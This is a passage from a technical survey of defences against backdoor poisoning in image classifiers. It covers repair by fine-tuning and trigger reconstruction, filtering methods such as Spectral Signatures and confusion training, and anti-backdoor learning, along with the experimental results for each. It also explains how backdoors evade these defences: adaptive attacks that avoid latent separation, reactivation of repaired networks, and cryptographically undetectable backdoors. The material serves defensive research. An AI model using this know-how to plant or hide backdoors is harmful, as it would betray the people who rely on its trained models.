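
A firm that finds a backdoor may have no replacement for the network. Repair methods usually involve fine-tuning, or training the existing network a little further, on a small set of clean images. But ordinary fine-tuning provides little training signal to change how the network responds to a trigger, because none of those images contains one.

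Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed Fine-Pruning in 2018. It first removes the neurons that respond least to clean images, on the theory that some of them activate only when the trigger is present. Fine-tuning then recovers accuracy lost on the real task.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), published in 2021 by the same group as anti-backdoor learning, uses two copies of the network. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean images. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same images with an extra loss that penalises differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. An attention map sums a layer's squared activations at each position to show where in the image the layer responds most strongly. If the student still responds strongly to an irrelevant corner, the extra loss pushes its map towards the teacher's. The method can only help if fine-tuning has already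 weakened the backdoor in the teacher. NAD is a standard baseline in tests of anti-backdoor learning.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) target the backdoor more directly in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. A trigger-activated change is the difference a trigger makes to the network's neuron activations. A defender can't measure it without the trigger, but may be able to estimate it at the last layer before the network's final classification. That layer turns an image into a latent representation $\hat{x}$, and the network then picks the class $k$ with the highest score. Apart from a constant for each class, the score is $w_k^\top\hat{x}$, where $w_k$ is a vector of weights.

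The defender looks for the smallest vector $s_k$ that sends every clean image to class $k$ when added to its representation:

$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i+s_k)\ge 0\;\text{ for all images } i \text{ and classes } j\neq k.$$

The constraint requires that class $k$ score at least as high as every other class on every shifted image. With 2,500 images and ten classes, this gives 22,500 conditions for each $k$, but the defender needs to keep only the strictest one for each competing class, which leaves nine. The method resembles Neural Cleanse but searches over representations instead of pixels. This makes the problem convex, so a standard solver can find the global minimum.

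If one class has an unusually short vector, the defender treats it as the target class $p$ and fine-tunes the network on

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(g(\hat{x}_i+s_p),y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $g$ is the final classification step. The first term preserves the real task. The second trains the network to give the correct label even after a shift that imitates the trigger, and $\beta$ sets the balance.

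Iwahana and colleagues gave each repair method 5% of the training set as clean data (2,500 images on CIFAR-10). They used a poisoning rate of 10%. The table lists the attack earlier called Dynamic as IAB. The only new attack is Lira, which learns a trigger that is hard to see. Each cell gives the clean accuracy, then the ASR.

| Attack | No repair | Fine-Pruning | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
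| BadNets | 93.8% / 100% | 93.7% / 100% | 92.0% / 10.9% |
| Trojan | 94.0% / 100% | 93.5% / 2.1% | 92.0% / 1.0% |
| Blend | 93.3% / 99.9% | 93.1% / 14.0% | 91.8% / 1.7% |
| WaNet | 93.4% / 99.6% | 93.4% / 0.8% | 92.4% / 0.5% |
| IAB | 93.6% / 98.8% | 93.4% / 0.3% | 92.4% / 0.4% |
| Lira | 94.3% / 100% | 93.9% / 0.2% | 92.8% / 0.1% |

Fine-Pruning keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy but has no effect on BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the table. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes, it left an average ASR of 65.4%, compared with 2.4% for reconstruction. Inactivity on clean images evidently isn't a reliable sign that a neuron belongs to the backdoor.

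On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the network towards parameters where small changes do little harm, had a higher average clean accuracy than Iwahana and colleagues' reconstruction method (92.9% against 92.2%) and a lower average ASR (2.0% against 2.4%). These averages come from Iwahana and colleagues themselves, and they contradict their claim that reconstruction achieves superior results in any attack type, dataset and architecture. Reconstruction did have the best overall balance of accuracy and ASR on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where it cut the ASR from 99.8% to 0.4% while accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.9%.

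The test for the target class is less settled than the repair. It scores each class using the ordinary mean and standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the target class in backdoored networks scored between −2.4 and −2.9, close to −3, the lowest score possible with ten classes. The lowest score in a clean network was −1.5, so a threshold of −2 separates them. On TinyImageNet, however, the lowest score in a clean network was −2.45. Iwahana and colleagues used a threshold of −3.5 there and say that the threshold should depend on the dataset. A defender who has only a single network of unknown origin has no known clean and backdoored networks to use in setting it.

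Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, also work with latent representations, but they use directions between classes. The defender computes a prototype $P_c$ for each class $c$, which is roughly the average representation of its clean images. The vector

$$V_c=P_t-P_c$$

then points from class $c$ to the target class $t$, which the defender finds with Neural Cleanse. During fine-tuning, an extra loss penalises movement along this direction. The defender doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, only to assume that it pushes images roughly towards the target class.

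Their tests on CIFAR-10 used a 1% poisoning rate and about 5% of the training set as clean data. The table again gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

| Attack | No repair | NAD | Prototype-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.3% / 88.9% | 92.6% / 4.9% | 90.7% / 0.8% |
| Trojan | 93.0% / 100% | 93.1% / 99.8% | 83.6% / 6.8% |
| Blend | 93.1% / 92.9% | 80.8% / 3.8% | 86.1% / 4.9% |
| SIG | 92.9% / 89.0% | 81.8% / 6.8% | 87.2% / 0.3% |
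| WaNet | 90.0% / 97.6% | 93.3% / 10.9% | 88.5% / 2.4% |
| IAB | 90.5% / 91.0% | 93.0% / 80.5% | 89.4% / 2.7% |

NAD fails against Trojan and IAB and lowers accuracy by more than ten points on two other attacks. Prototype-guided repair works against all six attacks, though it lowers accuracy by more than nine points on Trojan. It does considerably worse on TinyImageNet, where it leaves an attack success rate of 14% to 21% and lowers clean accuracy by 9 to 16 points. NAD leaves an attack success rate of 66% to 90% on the same dataset.

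Amula and colleagues also tested triggers that could occur naturally in a photograph. They trained networks to recognise ten celebrities, with sunglasses, a face tattoo or a mask as the trigger. Their repair brought the ASR below 5% in all three cases, but with sunglasses the clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.7%, which may be too low for the repaired network to be useful.

The two sets of experiments gave very different results for FT-SAM. On CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 2.1% for Trojan and 4.5% for Blend in the tests by Iwahana and colleagues, but 88.1% and 49.7% in those by Amula and colleagues. The triggers and training settings also differ, so the poisoning rate may not be the only cause. But Amula and colleagues report that earlier repairs fall well short of their published results when the rate is 1% instead of 10%. Good results at 10% are therefore little evidence that a repair will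 work at lower rates, and a defender doesn't know which rate the attacker used.

### Can a repaired network regain its backdoor?

A repaired network with a low ASR may still contain a dormant backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned repaired networks on very few poisoned examples and found that the backdoor quickly came back. They explain that many repairs leave the parameters close to those of the backdoored network, so a little training is enough to restore the backdoor.

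In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) reactivated the backdoor in repaired networks by adding a small perturbation to the original trigger, without any retraining. The attack also worked when the attacker could only query the network.

A backdoor can return after a repair even when nobody is attacking the repaired network. In one variant of their method, Iwahana and colleagues pruned the neurons most affected by the reconstructed change, which cut the ASR for BadNets on GTSRB from 100% to 0.3%. Fine-tuning on the clean images then raised it to 98.8%. Clean images can't teach the network a trigger, so the pruning must have left enough of the backdoor for ordinary training to restore it. A firm that repairs a downloaded network and then adapts it to its own task would be doing much the same thing.

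An attacker who wants to restore the backdoor by fine-tuning the repaired network on poisoned data must get hold of the network again or poison the owner's next dataset, and the owner can guard against both. Min and colleagues also propose a repair that moves the parameters further from those of the backdoored network, which makes the backdoor harder to relearn. The perturbed trigger is more worrying because the attacker only has to submit an image. But small perturbations can also fool networks that never had a backdoor, so part of the attack's success may come from this weakness. Its success rate should be compared with that of an equally strong perturbation on a cleanly trained network. A defender should at least test a repaired network again after any further training, and with altered versions of the trigger if the trigger is known.

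### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A more fundamental objection is that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, meaning no test whose running time grows at a reasonable rate with the size of the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

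Their first construction works for any network and defeats any defender who can only query it. It relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer takes a clean network and adds a hidden check for a valid signature in the input. If there is one, the network gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves as before. With the key, the attacker can turn an ordinary input into a signed one by changing it slightly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored network differs from the clean one.

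A defender who can read the parameters might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from this defender, but the proof covers only some simple kinds of network. In one kind, the trainer draws a large set of random features and then trains only a final layer on top. A malicious trainer draws the features from a slightly different distribution, which depends on a secret, and does everything else honestly. Even a defender with all the parameters and the training data would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard to distinguish these features from honestly drawn ones.

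Both results require an attacker who controls the training, or at least its random choices. Someone who can only add altered images to a dataset can't insert a signature check or choose the random features, so the theorems apply to a firm that downloads a network from a stranger but not to one that trains its own network on scraped data. Neural Cleanse or CEPA can still catch careless or unsophisticated attackers' backdoors in a downloaded network, but a clean result can't rule out a backdoor of this kind. No such proof covers a defender with full access to the parameters of the deep image classifiers discussed here, so it remains an open question whether an attacker could hide a backdoor that well in one of them.

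A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that no one can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show how to do this when the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure. Suppose the true function $h$ is linear, so that $h(x)=h(x+r)-h(r)$ for any $r$. To evaluate a suspicious input $x$, the defender picks a random $r$, queries the network at $x+r$ and at $r$, and subtracts the second output from the first. Both queries look random, so they are unlikely to contain the trigger even if $x$ does. In practice the network makes some errors, so the defender has to combine many such queries. The defender doesn't need access to the parameters or to know whether there is a backdoor.

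The proofs cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and some others with a similarly simple structure. No such formula is known for classifying images, so the method doesn't carry over to image classifiers. The repair methods above can also run without detection, though with no guarantee. When Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned against shifts towards randomly chosen classes, without trying to identify the target, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 4.7% and the clean accuracy 90.6%. A variant of the method by Amula and colleagues treats each class in turn as the target, and reduced the ASR to 1.0% for an attack that sends every class to the next one. These results concern ordinary backdoors, however, and Goldwasser and colleagues also showed in 2022 that a malicious trainer can build a network whose backdoor survives further training by gradient descent, which fine-tuning relies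 on.

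## How do passive defences use a backdoored model to find the poison?

A defender who has the training data can look for the backdoor in the examples that caused it. Passive defences usually do this in five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Run every training example through this network and record its latent representation, usually at one of the last layers.
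3. Within each class, look for examples whose representations stand apart from the rest.
4. Delete those examples.
5. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Passive defences search one class at a time because the attacker gives all the poison the same label. In the running example, the images labelled "airplane" include real airplanes and also cats and trucks with a chequered square. The backdoored network classifies them all as airplanes, but it recognises the real ones by their shape and the others by the square. This difference should show up in the latent representations.

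### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the poison along the direction in which a class varies most. Write $R(x_i)$ for the representation of the $i$-th of $n$ images in a class. The defender computes the average $\hat{R}$, subtracts it from every representation, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $M$. The top right singular vector $v$ of $M$ is the unit vector along which the centred representations are most spread out. Each image gets the score

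$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2,$$

its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the highest scores in each class, taking 1.5 times as many images as the largest number they think could be poisoned.

This works if $v$ points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned representation. If $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariances within the clean and poisoned groups, the covariance of the whole class is

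$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The first two terms describe variation within the groups. The last term comes from the gap between the groups and adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along $\Delta$ and none at right angles to it.

For example, a class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images has $\varepsilon = 1/11$. If the variance within each group is at most 1 in any direction and the two averages are 9 units apart, the gap adds a variance of 6.7 along $\Delta$. This is far more than the natural variation in any direction, so $v$ points almost exactly along $\Delta$. The overall average lies close to the clean group because that group is much larger. An image at the centre of the clean group therefore scores about 0.7, and one at the centre of the poisoned group scores about 67.

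With only 50 poisoned images at the same distance, the gap adds a variance of only 0.8. The direction of greatest spread might then reflect the difference between jets and propeller planes more than the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the groups if $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within a group. This requires a gap of about 8 standard deviations for 500 poisoned images and about 25 for 50. They didn't try to find the best constant, so smaller gaps may be enough in practice, but less poison always needs a wider gap. Their definition of separation also allows a few misses, so up to 45 of the 500 poisoned images in the earlier example could still score below the threshold.

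Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. When they added poisoned cars to the images labelled "cat", the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison, because ordinary pictures vary too much. Training makes the trigger stand out, since its signal must be strong enough to override everything else in the image.

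In Tran and colleagues' main tests with 500 poisoned images in the target class, at most seven remained after filtering in any test. The retrained networks' ASR was within about one percentage point of a cleanly trained network's. They also tested a more varied class by merging cats and dogs into a single class of pets and adding poisoned cars to it, and the filter removed every poisoned car.

### Activation Clustering

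Spectral Signatures ranks the images but doesn't determine whether a class contains any poison. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) divides each class into two groups and tests whether one is poison. It compresses the last hidden layer's activations to ten dimensions and groups them with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

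On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, this method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. But k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender still needs a way to tell whether a class is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

The method that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the two groups within each class. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, whereas a class with 15% poison split 15 to 85. The difference disappears at higher poisoning rates. One class of traffic signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71, and a clean class of digits split 30 to 70.

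Another measure, the silhouette score, shows how much closer the points are to their own group than to the other one. The score was between 0.09 and 0.33 for poisoned classes and between 0.07 and 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap.

The most reliable test is to train a new network without the suspicious group and use it to classify the images in that group. The new network should mostly classify real airplanes as airplanes, but it should classify cats with a square as cats because it wasn't trained to associate the square with airplanes. The defender divides the number of images that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. The ratio was at most 0.13 for every poisoned class and at least 3.5 for every clean one.

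This test also identifies the true class of the poisoned images, so the defender can correct their labels instead of deleting them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues did this for a digit classifier, then continued training it on the corrected images. The backdoor was gone after 14 passes through those images, while training a new network took 80 passes through the full dataset.

### The cost of mistakes

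A filter that catches 98% of the 5,000 poisoned images in the running example still leaves 100, and one that catches 99% leaves 50. Even that few can be enough for a working backdoor. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that the Blend attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 81.4% of the time with 100 poisoned images and 69.7% of the time with 50.

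Weaker triggers need more poisoned examples to work. In one test by Tran and colleagues, 250 poisoned images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of only 74.2%. The filter missed 57 of them, but the retrained network's ASR was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network.

A filter can also discard clean images, and if the dataset contains no poison, everything it discards is clean. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, ran several filters on unpoisoned data and trained new networks on the remaining images. SPECTRE (2021) refines Spectral Signatures with an estimate of how clean examples vary. SCAn (2021) also uses statistics of the clean data. The last row is Qi, Xie and colleagues' own method, which trains its network differently.

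| Filter | Clean CIFAR-10 images discarded | Clean traffic signs discarded | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 94.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 15.0% | 39.1% | 91.3% |
| Activation Clustering | 3.5% | 7.1% | 91.6% |
| SCAn | 2.4% | 2.1% | 92.8% |
| SPECTRE | 7.5% | 3.1% | 92.0% |
| Confusion training | 2.2% | 3.3% | 92.2% |

Spectral Signatures discards the most clean images because the defender decides in advance how many images to remove. The filter removes 1.5 times the number of poisoned images the defender allows for, so allowing for 500 in each class of 5,000 removes 750 from every class, which is the 15% in the table. Tests on poisoned data can understate this loss. When Qi and colleagues planted 150 poisoned images, the filter discarded only 4% to 5% of the clean ones. That is consistent with setting the limit to the true number, since removing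 225 images from each of ten classes takes out 4.5% of the dataset. A real defender doesn't know the true number and has to choose between a high limit that wastes clean data and a low one that may leave poison behind.

The loss of accuracy depends on more than the number of discarded images. Activation Clustering removed fewer than half as many CIFAR-10 images as SPECTRE but lowered accuracy slightly more. It removes whole clusters, so its mistakes may be concentrated in a few classes. If they all fell in one class, the 3.5% would be about a third of that class.

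### Attacks that hide among the clean examples

All four of the older filters in the table require poisoned images to separate from clean ones in latent space. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave an early sign that they might not. It describes an attack whose poisoned images have correct labels and don't show the trigger. The target class had 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned. Spectral Signatures flagged 135 images but found no poison for most pairs of source and target classes, even though the defender was told which class was the target. Guo and colleagues also note that a trigger as subtle as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 can leave poisoned and clean images poorly separated.

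In their paper on latent separability, Qi and colleagues tried to prevent the separation by altering only the training data. They reasoned that the separation occurs because the network learns an unusually strong trigger signal to override the rest of the image, and because it can fit the poisoned images without using their content. They designed Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, two attacks that also defeated STRIP, to remove both causes.

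Both attacks use laundry, which means leaving the correct labels on some triggered training images. A network that predicted the attacker's target class whenever it saw the trigger would misclassify these images, so it has to combine the trigger with the content of the image. As a result, its representations of the poisoned images stay closer to those of ordinary images.

The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using a stronger trigger on the finished network than in training. In Adap-Blend, half of the triggered training images keep their correct labels. The attacker cuts the overlay into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each training image at 15% strength, then uses the whole overlay at 20% on the finished network. In Adap-Patch, two thirds of the triggered images keep their correct labels. Each training image gets one of four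 faint patches, and the attacker later applies two of them at full strength. Varying the pieces and patches also keeps the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster.

Each attack in the next table used 150 mislabelled images on CIFAR-10. The cells give the share of these images that the filter caught, then the ASR after retraining.

| Filter | BadNets | Blend | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
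| None | 0% / 99.9% | 0% / 89.0% | 0% / 76.5% | 0% / 97.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0% / 1.3% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% / 1.1% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 76.0% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 78.2% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 6.9% / 69.0% | 0% / 94.8% |

At this low poisoning rate, three of the four filters already failed against plain Blend, an attack from 2017. The fourth, SPECTRE, failed only against a new attack.

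Hiding the poison weakens the attack. Adap-Blend succeeds less often than Blend, and its success rate fell to 56.5% when the number of correctly labelled images was raised from 150 to 450. The attacker also can't make up for this by adding much more poison, because the filters began to work again when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 mislabelled images.

Detection also depends on the network. These tests used a small one with about 270,000 parameters. In their second paper, Qi and colleagues used one with about 11 million, and SPECTRE then caught 90.2% of the poison from Adap-Blend and 77.8% from Adap-Patch. On traffic signs, it caught none from either attack, even with the larger network. A defender can choose a network that tends to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, but has no simple way to check that it has done so on a new dataset.

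### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues blame these failures on the workflow. The defender trains in the ordinary way and hopes the poison will stand out, although the attacker could have designed it not to. But once the attacker has handed over the data, the defender can train on it in any way. The network used for filtering doesn't have to be accurate, since nobody will deploy it.

In confusion training, the defender tries to produce a network that fits the poison and fails on everything else. They start from the ordinary backdoored network and continue training on two kinds of batches. One is a batch $(\tilde{X},\tilde{Y})$ from the suspect dataset. The other is a batch $X'$ of trusted clean images with random wrong labels $Y^*$. The loss is

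$$\frac{\ell\big(f(\tilde{X}),\tilde{Y}\big)+(\lambda-1)\,\ell\big(f(X'),Y^*\big)}{\lambda},$$

with $\lambda$ above 2, so that the wrong labels count for more than the suspect dataset.

The wrong labels disrupt how the network classifies ordinary cats and airplanes, but they don't affect the link between the square and "airplane", because none of the trusted images contains the square. The defender draws new wrong labels at every step, which stops the network from memorising them. At the end, the defender flags every training image that the network still assigns to its given label. A real airplane will usually get some other label, but a cat with the square will still be classified as an airplane.

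The full method repeats this several times. After each round, the defender sets aside the images with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, and continues with the rest. The share of poison in the remaining images grows each round, which makes the backdoor easier to learn and the real task harder.

With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training caught at least 96% of the poison from each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, including Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The retrained networks all had an ASR below 4%. On ImageNet-1K, it caught at least 99.5% of the poison from three simpler attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues filtered ImageNet with a small network and then trained a much larger one on the remaining data. The larger network reached a clean accuracy of about 81% with an ASR of zero. The owner can reuse the filtered data for any later model, which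 is a practical advantage over defences that produce only a single clean network.

The method depends heavily on the trusted images. With 250 of them, it still caught at least 84% of the poison from every attack, but it discarded up to 21% of the clean images. Clean accuracy stayed above 91%, so a model can evidently be trained well on CIFAR-10 without that much of the data. Guo, Pintor and colleagues measured much lower accuracies in 2025 with only 100 trusted images, which suggests that the method stops working well not far below 250.

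The method also needs a network that trains easily. Qi and colleagues got stable results with two of the four network designs they tried, but the method often failed with the other two. An attacker could also try to make the backdoor depend on the real task, so that disrupting one disrupts the other. In one such attack, where each class had the next one as its target, the catch rate fell to 86.6%, though the attack success rate after retraining was only 5.7%. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks of this kind may exist and that the method has no guarantee.

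In confusion training, the defender changes the training procedure only to filter the dataset, whereas some active defences sort the examples while training the final network.

### Can a trigger be told apart from a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that finding the poison is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the attack or the data. They pasted hats onto some cat images in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on this data tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had hats on. By any ordinary definition, this is a clean-label backdoor. But a dataset could easily contain many pictures of cats in hats by chance, and a filter that looks only at the data can't determine whether an attacker put them there.

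Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to another picture can make a network trained on the original dataset choose that class. On CIFAR-10, antlers do the same for "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports tests of Activation Clustering on such backdoors. Sets of images with and without the trigger got similar silhouette scores, and many of the clean sets scored higher.

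It follows that every filter has to rely on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Adap-Blend does this to latent separability. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by what happens when the training set gains one more example with the feature. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin by which networks favour the given label on images with feature $\phi$, when exactly $k$ of their training images had that feature. The strength is

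$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature present in the same number of images. It is appealing because an attacker can't easily violate it without weakening the attack. The trigger has no effect on a network trained without poisoned images but produces the attacker's chosen label when all of them are included, so the margin has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and the defender would have good reason to remove it first.

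To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From these they estimated how much each training image affects the network's output on every other image. Poisoned images should strongly support each other, because the network learns the same trigger from each one. The defender searches for the group with the greatest mutual support, repeats the search from many random starting points, and removes the 10% of images that appear most often in the groups found. If the trigger is the strongest feature and the estimates are accurate enough, an exact search provably finds the poison, but it is too slow to use, so the practical version is approximate.

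In tests on eight variants of dirty-label and clean-label attacks, the retrained networks classified between 83% and 85% of triggered images correctly, almost the same as for ordinary images. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In one variant with 5% poison, the assumption failed at first because half of the dataset already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the images instead of half solved the problem, but a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate would have to try several subset sizes.

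An older filter, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did better than Khaddaj and colleagues' method on both triggered and ordinary images in six of the eight variants. It assumes that poisoned examples don't help the network with clean ones. That assumption can fail for clean-label attacks, and in the variant with 10% clean-label poison the filter got only 71.3% of triggered images right, compared with 84.7% for the newer method. Khaddaj and colleagues' method therefore seems most useful for testing the assumption, since few defenders have the computing power to train 100,000 networks to clean one dataset.

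Latent separation takes far less computation to check, and researchers still build filters on it. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the 2018 method to models that process program code. Every attack it examines succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The filter compares each example's representation with the average for its label, so it still depends on poisoned examples having different representations from clean ones.

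## How does anti-backdoor learning train a clean model from poisoned data?

Passive defences need a second training run after the filtering. In 2021, Li, Koren and colleagues proposed anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which is designed to produce a clean network in a single run on the poisoned data. The defender needs no trusted clean images and doesn't have to know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate.

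### Networks learn the poison first

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a small network normally on each version, and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones during the first few epochs, or passes through the training set. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned images fell faster as they raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% and then 10%.

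One reason is that the poisoned images all share a simple feature. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, adds that they all push the network towards one class, so their effects on the parameters reinforce each other. Clean images push it towards many different classes. *DLP* (2024) also points out that attackers tend to pick triggers that are easy to learn, such as a fixed simple picture, because these make the attack more effective.

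Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily keep the network from learning the trigger early, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes the attack weak or requires much more poison. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) similarly measures a model's vulnerability by how quickly it learns the backdoor examples. But an attacker only needs the network to learn the trigger by the end of training, and most of the trouble for ABL comes from attacks in which the network doesn't learn it first.

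ABL also relies on the fact that a backdoor usually sends every triggered image to one target class. Training the network to stop giving that label to a few poisoned images should therefore break the link between trigger and class for the other poisoned images too.

### The objective

A defender who knew which examples were poisoned could minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_b}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

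where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set, and $D_c$ and $D_b$ are again the clean and the poisoned examples. The minus sign reverses the usual goal for the poison. Training now raises the loss on a cat with the chequered square and the label "airplane", so the network learns not to call it an airplane.

The defender can't compute this because $D_b$ is unknown. Training for a while and taking the images with the lowest loss gives a poor estimate of $D_b$ by itself. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with BadNets at 10% poisoning. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned, compared with about 10% expected from random selection. By that stage the network also fits many of the clean images well, so the losses of clean and poisoned images overlap.

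### Keeping clean losses from falling

To keep the groups apart, the defender stops the loss on clean images from getting close to zero. For the first 20 epochs, ABL minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

over the whole dataset $D$, with a threshold $\gamma$ of 0.5. LGA stands for local gradient ascent. The loss here is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to an image's label. A loss of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a probability of about 61%.

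If an image has a loss of 1.3, the network gives its label a probability of 27%. Since $1.3-0.5$ is positive, the sign is $+1$ and the image contributes $+1.3$ to the objective. Training reduces this contribution, as usual, by making the network more confident in the label. If the loss is 0.2, the probability is 82%. Here $0.2-0.5$ is negative, so the sign is $-1$ and the image contributes $-0.2$. Training can reduce this contribution only by raising the loss, for example to 0.3, which makes the network less confident. When the loss rises past 0.5, the sign changes back, so the loss of an ordinary image ends up fluctuating around the threshold.

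The same rule applies to the poisoned images, but according to Li and colleagues, their loss falls too quickly for the rule to hold it near the threshold. Cross-entropy may help to explain this. If the network gives an image's label the probability $p$, the loss changes with the score for that label at a rate of $1-p$. This rate is 0.33 at a loss of 0.4, but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01. The rule therefore pushes back about 33 times as hard on an image just below the threshold as on one whose loss is almost zero.

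After the 20 epochs, the defender isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. In the BadNets tests on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a twelve-class subset of ImageNet, every image isolated with the threshold in place was poisoned. Li and colleagues got similar results with flooding, an older technique against overfitting that uses the loss $|\ell-b|+b$. For a single image and $b=\gamma$, this loss changes the parameters in exactly the same way as the sign rule.

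Isolation adds about four minutes to a CIFAR-10 training run of 40 minutes.

### Unlearning the backdoor from 500 images

The defender then has a small set $\widehat{D}_b$ of isolated images and a large set $\widehat{D}_c$ of all the others. In the remaining epochs, ABL minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\widehat{D}_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\widehat{D}_b}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

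This is the objective the defender wanted, but with the estimated sets instead of the true ones. GGA stands for global gradient ascent, and it is called "global" because no threshold limits how far the loss on the isolated images may rise.

In practice, Li and colleagues added a stage between isolation and unlearning. They trained the network in the ordinary way for 60 epochs on the full dataset, including the isolated images, to recover clean accuracy. They unlearned the backdoor only in the last 20 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of the initial 0.1. The network therefore learns the backdoor thoroughly before unlearning it, so ABL looks more like a way to repair a backdoored model than its name suggests.

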